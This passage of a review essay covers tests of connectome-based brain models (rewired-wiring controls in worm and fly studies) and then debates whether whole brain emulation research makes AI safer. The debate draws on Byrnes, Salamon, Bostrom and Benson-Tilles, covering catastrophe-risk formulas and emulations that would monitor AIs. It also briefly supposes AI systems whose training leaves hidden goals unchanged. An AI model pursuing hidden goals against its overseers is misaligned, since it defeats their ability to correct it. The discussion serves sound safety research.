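A positive score means the two groups alternate, and a joint scores zero if either group is hardly active. The real nerve cords scored 0.31 and 0.17, while the best rewired versions of each scored about 0.15 and 0.08.

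They could also explain the difference. In the real wiring, neurons that excite one group tend to inhibit the opposing group, usually through another neuron, and none of the rewired networks had this pattern. When Guan and colleagues swapped inputs between the opposing groups, the coordination disappeared but the rhythm continued. So almost any wiring can produce a rhythm, which may be why a worm's brain was good enough for the sphinx. Coordination is better evidence if it comes from the wiring rather than from a trained controller.

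### Wiring as a starting point for learning

Other researchers let training change more of the model and ask whether real wiring helps it learn. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a controller based on the FlyWire map to walk, turn and fly. On the sharpest turns, its average error was 8.3 degrees, compared with 13.6 for a rewired version and 13.9 for an ordinary artificial network with no fly wiring. A video of one fly walking could not have shown that the real wiring did best.

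Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, kept the male fly's wiring but replaced its connection strengths with trained ones. The network learned to add numbers with totals up to 100 and got 93% of unfamiliar sums right, compared with 68% for rewired networks. It also did better than the rewired networks at matching simple English sentences to a sequence of touches on the fly's legs. The results suggest that fly wiring is a good design for a learning system, which is interesting for brain-like AI, but they don't make the network a better copy of a fly, since no fly can do either task.

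Real wiring does not always give a network an advantage. In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, Dhiman (2026) found that a model of the fly's visual system seemed to learn much faster than a random network, but both had started from settings that suited the real wiring. When they started from the same untrained settings, the advantage vanished. A stricter control, which kept each neuron's number of connections, also removed a difference in how active the networks were. This second result is less convincing because Dhiman made only 250,000 swaps among 1.5 million connections, which would leave about 70% of the original wiring in place. Training also lasted only five or ten steps.

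*Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) describes an experiment on the fly's compass, a ring of neurons that tracks which way the animal is facing. Thirty rewired versions of this circuit all tracked turns better than the real one after training, even though the link between wiring and function seems unusually clear in the compass. The model sent the same turning signal to all the cells that receive it, which may have put the real circuit at a disadvantage.

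### How to test a brain model

Zanichelli and colleagues list the lack of agreed tests among the field's main problems, more than a decade after Seung made the same complaint about Blue Brain. The experiments above suggest several tests that would be harder to pass than a convincing video:

- Shuffle the wiring, and give the shuffled model the same training and the same search for good settings. The shuffle can preserve more or less of the original. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) uses a graded series, and its strictest version keeps the lengths of each neuron's connections.
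- Replace the brain model with a constant, a random signal or a few lines of code. If the animal still behaves normally, its behaviour is no evidence for the brain model.
- Silence or activate neurons that nobody used in building the model, write down what it predicts, and then do the same to live animals. Shiu and colleagues did this for feeding.
- Compare the activity inside the model with recordings from the animal, including when the animal is doing nothing in particular. Carboncopies asks, for example, whether a digital fly's compass works as a real one does.
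- Look for something that only one individual learned. Without it, even an excellent model is a generic fly.

Testing the model's behaviour in new situations would also help, since a model that has only memorised one song or one path will fail in them. But an ordinary trained program can cope with some new situations too, so these tests can't replace tests on the neurons.

Passing one of the tests isn't enough. Minnick's simulated fly easily beat its shuffled version even though most of its smell cells fired at the wrong times, a fault found only by comparing it with recordings from real flies. A match with recordings can also mislead. In 2024 Diego Aldarondo and colleagues trained an artificial network to move a simulated rat's body as real rats move. The network's internal activity predicted activity in two areas of the rats' brains better than any measure of the rats' movements did, although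 it used none of the wiring of a rat's brain.

The disturbance tests are the most demanding, because a model that matches an animal for the wrong reasons will probably go wrong when someone changes part of it. They are practical in flies, but nobody could run more than a few on a person. Modellers would therefore have to show in animals that their methods work, then trust them on a human brain they could only partly check.

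## Whether emulation research makes AI safer or more dangerous

People who worry about AI disagree about whether to speed up brain emulation or leave it alone. Most fear that somebody will build an AI that is far more capable than people and has goals that are bad for us. Some think emulated humans could help prevent this, while others think the research would give AI developers better algorithms long before it produced a human emulation.

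### The hope of getting emulations first

In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Byrnes explains how emulation could make AI safer. With an emulation of a person, "we kinda know what we're getting". Emulated researchers could work on making AI safe. Emulations could also do the jobs that companies want AI for, which would make a ban on AI easier to maintain. Or their makers could gradually improve them into a superintelligence that still cared about people. A reader of the essay added that an AI could study an emulation to learn what humans value, even if the emulation ran too slowly to do useful research.

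In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon (2011) reported an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, where the vast majority thought emulation would make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) safer. Salamon gave three reasons. Psychologists already know a lot about people, so they could help choose whom to copy and design institutions that keep the copies honest. Many fast copies could monitor later, less humanlike AIs. And with much more thinking available for each unit of computing power, researchers could work on understanding an AI design instead of relying on brute force.

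The last two reasons depend on speed, which would help everyone who had access to emulations. If safety researchers could fit a thousand years of thought into a few years, so could people racing to build AI. This objection comes up in the LessWrong thread *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress toward a positive Singularity?*, where a commenter replies that whoever controlled the first emulations would have little reason to rush, since AI would give them little they didn't already have. The benefit therefore depends on who gets emulations first and how long they keep the lead.

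Participants in a workshop that followed the 2011 Singularity Summit gave only a 14% chance of a good outcome if AI came before emulation, yet their best guess was that humanity "should not accelerate" emulation technology. The deciding reason was that they expected work on emulation to bring machine superintelligence sooner, if it affected the date at all. They acknowledged many shortcomings in how they had collected opinions. In a discussion thread about the workshop's report, a commenter asked whether the same argument counted against speeding up AI research, and the answer was yes.

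### Technology coupling

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom used the term "technology coupling" for cases where work on one technology tends to produce another. His main example, as summarized in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 27* (2015), is that people who try to emulate a brain may end up with brain-like AI, which copies no individual and need not share anyone's values. Bostrom considered brain-like AI less safe than other kinds of AI.

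One commenter in the LessWrong thread doubted that emulation research and AI development were strongly coupled. The commenter argued that knowing how to model a neuron accurately isn't enough to build a mind, just as understanding transistors isn't enough to write an AI program. Another replied that evolution has already shaped neurons for intelligence and that researchers can learn how to connect them by studying the brain. Some of the brain's subsystems are also simpler than others, so researchers will probably be able to run those long before they can run the whole brain.

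Even if emulations did come first, somebody might still build a more capable AI later, and people would have to survive both transitions. Let *e* be the chance of catastrophe when emulations arrive, *q* the chance when AI follows them, and *a* the chance if AI arrives without emulations. Getting emulations first is safer only if

1 − (1 − *e*)(1 − *q*) < *a*

If, for illustration, *a* is 30% and *e* is 10%, then *q* has to be below about 22%. Bostrom had some reasons to expect the second transition to be safer. AI would be less of a shock to a world that already contained fast, numerous emulations, and the people trying to control the AI would be closer to it in ability. The leading emulation project might also be far enough ahead to develop AI without hurrying. Bostrom still found the overall effect unclear.

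We can add coupling to the calculation. Let *c* be the chance that a push for emulation produces brain-like AI instead, and *n* the chance of catastrophe if it does. The total risk is then

*c* · *n* + (1 − *c*) · [1 − (1 − *e*)(1 − *q*)]

If *e* and *q* are both 10% and *n* is 40%, the push does more harm than good once *c* is above about 52%. These numbers are invented, but they show why so much of the argument is about *c*. Byrnes thinks *c* is high because he expects somebody to build brain-like AI before any emulation is ready.

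80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, adapted Bostrom's points in a profile of emulation. The profile also lists early warning as an advantage, because researchers will very probably emulate a worm before a human, which would give society time to prepare.

### The argument from partial emulations

The most developed version of the coupling argument is *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a 2026 essay by Tsvi Benson-Tilles, who has worked on the theory of AI alignment. His argument goes roughly like this:

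1. A faithful emulation of a human would be very useful. It could improve its own mind and perhaps stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. Power might corrupt it, but Benson-Tilles thinks the risk would be worth taking.
2. Nobody will get there in one jump. Some features of the brain are much harder than others to reach, scan or model, so researchers will master them at different times and by degrees.
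3. On the way, researchers will be able to make partial emulations, such as an accurate long-term model of a single neuron or a working patch of cortex.
4. If the partial emulations aren't powerful, the project is still far from its goal. If they are, AI developers can enlarge them and train them for other purposes.
5. A patch of cortex has no human values to bring with it, so the research adds to the danger from AI until it succeeds completely.

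Benson-Tilles thinks that solving between 5% and 95% of the problems would be "quite bad", and that a project that makes much progress will most likely stop in that range. He says he is far from an expert in neuroscience and formed most of these opinions recently.

Benson-Tilles thinks it is implausible that such a large and lengthy project could keep everything secret until it had a complete emulation. Staff change jobs, and outsiders can learn a lot just from hearing that something is possible. He also rejects the idea that a project could copy a brain without ever understanding or modelling a piece of it, since anyone who can copy a whole brain can copy a small part.

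Uploads could also leave out the slow changes by which neurons learn, as Davidad's would. That might keep the most dangerous algorithms out of reach, but Benson-Tilles thinks a copy that was accurate for only a minute would be about as useful as a modern language model. One commenter hoped that many short-lived copies could pass work to one another. Benson-Tilles guessed that copies lasting half an hour wouldn't be enough to solve the problem of AI risk, that five or ten hours might be, and that a month probably would be. For a better estimate, he suggested asking scientists about a discovery that took them six months, and whether colleagues given their best notes halfway through could have finished it in another four and a half months.

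Researchers could also use machine learning to fill gaps in what they can measure. Benson-Tilles objects that finding an algorithm that works is much easier than finding the one the human brain uses, so filling gaps this way would tend to make the model more capable without making it more human. He imagines a model that behaves just like a person for 30 seconds, then gradually becomes alien as its artificial learning rules take effect.

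How serious this is depends on what the researchers train the model to do. A replacement part trained to match recordings of real neurons at least has a biological target, while one adjusted until the whole model performs well does not. Slow changes inside neurons govern how a person changes over time, but they are among the hardest things to record, so modellers would be most tempted to rely on performance when modelling them.

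### How much AI developers could take

Benson-Tilles concedes that AI research seems to have drawn little from neuroscience so far. He thinks this is because neuroscience hasn't yet progressed far enough to offer much that is useful. He may be right, but the fourth step of his argument still has no track record to support it.

The author of *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo written with help from an AI model, tried to put a number on the danger. The memo lists major innovations in deep learning and finds a strong debt to neuroscience in only two, the original idea of a neural network and the convolutional networks used for images. Backpropagation, the standard method of training, owes nothing significant to neuroscience, and neither does the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The memo's central guess is that neuroscience contributes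 3% of AI progress, and that $100 million for emulation would be about 7% of a year's relevant neuroscience. For each year that remains before AGI, the money would bring it closer by

0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

(The memo's author argues that the total doesn't grow with a longer wait, because the same $100 million becomes a smaller share of all the neuroscience done.)

Besides the average effect, the memo considers a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience makes a discovery that brings AGI five years closer. On those figures, $100 million would have about a 1 in 700 chance of funding that discovery. Someone who expects AGI to kill everyone might well find that risk unacceptable. The estimate assumes that emulation funding is no more likely than other neuroscience funding to uncover the brain's algorithms. Benson-Tilles thinks it is much more likely, because an emulation can't work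 without those algorithms.

He also has a good answer to people who say that AI companies don't need the brain. Supporters of emulation expect a copied human to do something decisive that existing AI can't. If the brain has such an ability, a project that reproduces it on a computer has created something AI companies would want. Otherwise, it is hard to see why the emulation would matter. A supporter could reply that an emulation's advantage is its trustworthiness, not its ability. That is a reasonable case for using emulations in jobs such as judging whether an AI's plans are acceptable, but a supporter who makes it gives up the hope that emulations would outthink the AI.

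Some commenters argued that even a working copy of an animal's brain would reveal little, since researchers can see every value inside a language model and still struggle to explain it. But AI developers can use a component without being able to explain it. Benson-Tilles's example is a mouse cortex, which somebody could copy many times and train. The networks trained on fly wiring are a small-scale precedent, but their results were mixed, and none shows that a connectome can improve a leading AI system.

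The claim that the research does harm until it fully succeeds also assumes that partial results do little for safety. *Digital people could make AI safer* suggests that neuroscience aimed at emulation could be useful long before emulation succeeds, for example by producing brain-computer interfaces that might help with alignment. Whether these early benefits outweigh the early dangers probably depends on the kind of research.

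### Byrnes's case for mapping connections

Byrnes thinks mapping connections does more good than harm. He bases this on a distinction between the learning algorithms of the cortex and the innate drives of the hypothalamus and brainstem, including those that make people care about each other. If researchers work out the learning algorithms first, they could build a powerful brain-like AI without knowing how to give it anything like compassion. He therefore wants them to understand the drives first and take as long as possible over the rest.

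He thinks a connectome would help if researchers mapped the hypothalamus and brainstem before the cortex. A connectome of the cortex would mostly record what the brain has learned, much as a trained network's weights do, and would show only indirectly how it learned. Scientists have also already published a huge number of papers on the cortex, so a map of it would add little. The hypothalamus and brainstem are much less studied and contain many small circuits with specialised jobs.

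In the comments on Benson-Tilles's essay, someone who is evidently Byrnes roughly estimates that these regions contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons and that researchers carefully characterise about ten a year. At that rate the work would take centuries. A connectome wouldn't explain the groups by itself, but it would show which ones most deserve a closer look.

IFP's *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* makes a similar case to policymakers. Existing brain maps leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. Mapping these structures might suggest better goals to train AI systems towards. Current training methods, which rely partly on people's ratings of answers, seem to shape outward behaviour and may leave hidden goals unchanged.

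Benson-Tilles has only a little sympathy for this. Mapping a whole brain includes mapping its cortex, and publishing the result would probably make a partial emulation easier to build. He also distrusts this kind of bargain. AI safety researchers have often accepted a little progress in AI in return for what they hoped would be a lot of progress in safety, and he thinks the results have been bad. He compares the funders of such work to a used-car buyer who knows there is probably a good car on the lot but can't tell which one.

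Byrnes agrees about the record but would separate safer research from more dangerous research by asking whether someone would have to make the discovery anyway to build AGI. A brain-like AGI needs a learning algorithm, so publishing one brings AGI closer. But people can build such an AGI without knowing how human compassion works, so they may never find out unless someone studies it deliberately. Benson-Tilles replies that such research is probably safe but won't solve the problem, partly because it stays safe by avoiding the core of intelligence. He thinks a safe AI needs values that stay the same as it rethinks and rewrites itself, and he doubts that anyone can understand this without understanding how intelligence works.

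This dispute stems from a disagreement about strategy. Benson-Tilles mainly wants to delay AGI, perhaps until people have found ways to make humans more intelligent, so almost any contribution to AI looks too dangerous. Byrnes doesn't expect a delay to last and wants the slow research on alignment to begin now.

Byrnes's test is useful, and it favours studying the hypothalamus over the cortex. But his case depends on what kind of AI turns out to be dangerous. In 2023 he expected language models to level off before they could transform the world, and he saw brain-like AI as the greater threat. If the first dangerous AI is instead developed from language models, a map of human drives will be harder to apply to it. The brain might still suggest better training goals, as IFP hopes, though nobody has shown that this works.

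### Which is likely to come first

Byrnes wrote in 2023 that it was "not crazy to hope" for whole human connectomes in the 2030s. A software engineer from the Princeton team that worked on the fly map replied that even a mouse connectome might take about ten years, and called that estimate somewhat optimistic. Byrnes has more recently mentioned a basic human connectome by 2040, or after 2050 if money is short.

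A connectome would only be a start toward emulation. The median respondent in the survey of neuroscientists gave a 50% chance of a human emulation by about 2125. Zanichelli and colleagues expect modellers of the human brain to rely heavily on animal data, because recording every cell in a human brain will probably never be possible.

The memo's author expects AGI within 20 years, probably within five to ten, and sees little overlap between that period and any plausible date for emulation. Forecasts from late 2026 are shorter still. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow it down. Even if that forecast is a decade too early, AI would still very probably arrive before emulation.

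### Whether AI could speed emulation up

AI software already traces most of the neurons in a brain map. Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect AI to drive much of the field's progress, including simulations that predict what circuits will do. Automatic proofreading alone would save a great deal of labor. Experts spent more than three and a half hours correcting each neuron in the cubic millimetre of human cortex, according to the memo. At that rate, a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours, or about 150 million people working for a year.

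Other steps would take time however intelligent the AI was. The memo estimates that scanning a human brain in a year would require about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers, or robots in their place. This is far fewer microscopes than Davidad estimates, partly because the memo assumes that engineers can combine the sharpest existing method with much faster optics, which nobody has yet done. To learn how neurons change over hours and days, researchers might have to grow them in dishes, which takes one to three months per batch. They would also want to emulate at least one mouse before destroying a human brain. The memo suggests that AGI could produce a human emulation in about six months if everything worked the first time and money were unlimited, but that more than a year is more realistic.

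So AI could shorten the wait from many decades to a year or two, but only once it had become extremely capable. By then there might be little for the emulation to do. The memo estimates that running one would cost about $40,000 an hour, using about 20,000 of the AI chips that were standard in 2023. It could think perhaps five times as fast as a person, so each subjective hour of thought would cost at least $8,000, compared with about $200 an hour for a senior human expert. At that speed, a thousand subjective years of research would take two centuries. Specialised chips might do much better, but the hope that emulations would solve alignment in a burst of fast thinking depends on hardware that doesn't exist.

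The memo's author also doubts that emulations would be more trustworthy than AI. Researchers can inspect and test a language model far more thoroughly than they can a person. Small chemical changes alter people's moods and judgement, so an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might be "effectively drunk or insane".

### If AI comes first

If AI development continues without a long pause, emulation will probably arrive too late to affect whether AI is safe. The argument about partial emulations is also much weaker in that case, because AI companies would already have dangerously powerful systems. Benson-Tilles concedes that if Flourish or a similar group worked out the brain's algorithms first, an emulation project couldn't add much danger and might be worth attempting. One commenter, who is interested in emulation as a way to revive people with preserved brains, expects it to come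 only after the hardest part of the transition to AI, if humanity survives that.

A long pause would make emulation more relevant. One commenter argues that once governments have banned AGI research, funding emulation is the safest thing to do, because researchers can check a mouse emulation against a real mouse and see whether they are making progress. The memo's author agrees that this is the best case for emulation but thinks it is unlikely, and calculates how much early funding would help. Suppose the pause has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month, and emulations would take *T* months to build. Finishing Δ months sooner makes a difference only if the pause would have collapsed during those last Δ months, which has a probability of about

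*h* · Δ · e^(−*hT*)

This probability is highest when *h* = 1/*T*. The memo estimates that $100 million would buy a Δ of 0.3, which, with *T* at 12 months, makes the probability at most 0.9%. The memo lowers this to 0.3% as more realistic. It then multiplies by a 1% chance of a world with such a pause and a use for emulations, and by a 10-percentage-point reduction in existential risk if they arrive in time, which gives a reduction of about three in a million. Every input is a guess, and if a pause were ten times as likely, the estimated benefit would be ten times as large.

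But a pause is also when partial emulations could do the most damage. Governments can monitor data centres but would find it much harder to notice a better algorithm in a neuroscience laboratory. Benson-Tilles calls emulation research "a kind of covert AGI algorithms research", which could weaken a pause even if everyone involved meant well. Supporters would have to show that they could test a mouse or monkey emulation without letting anyone else enlarge and train it.
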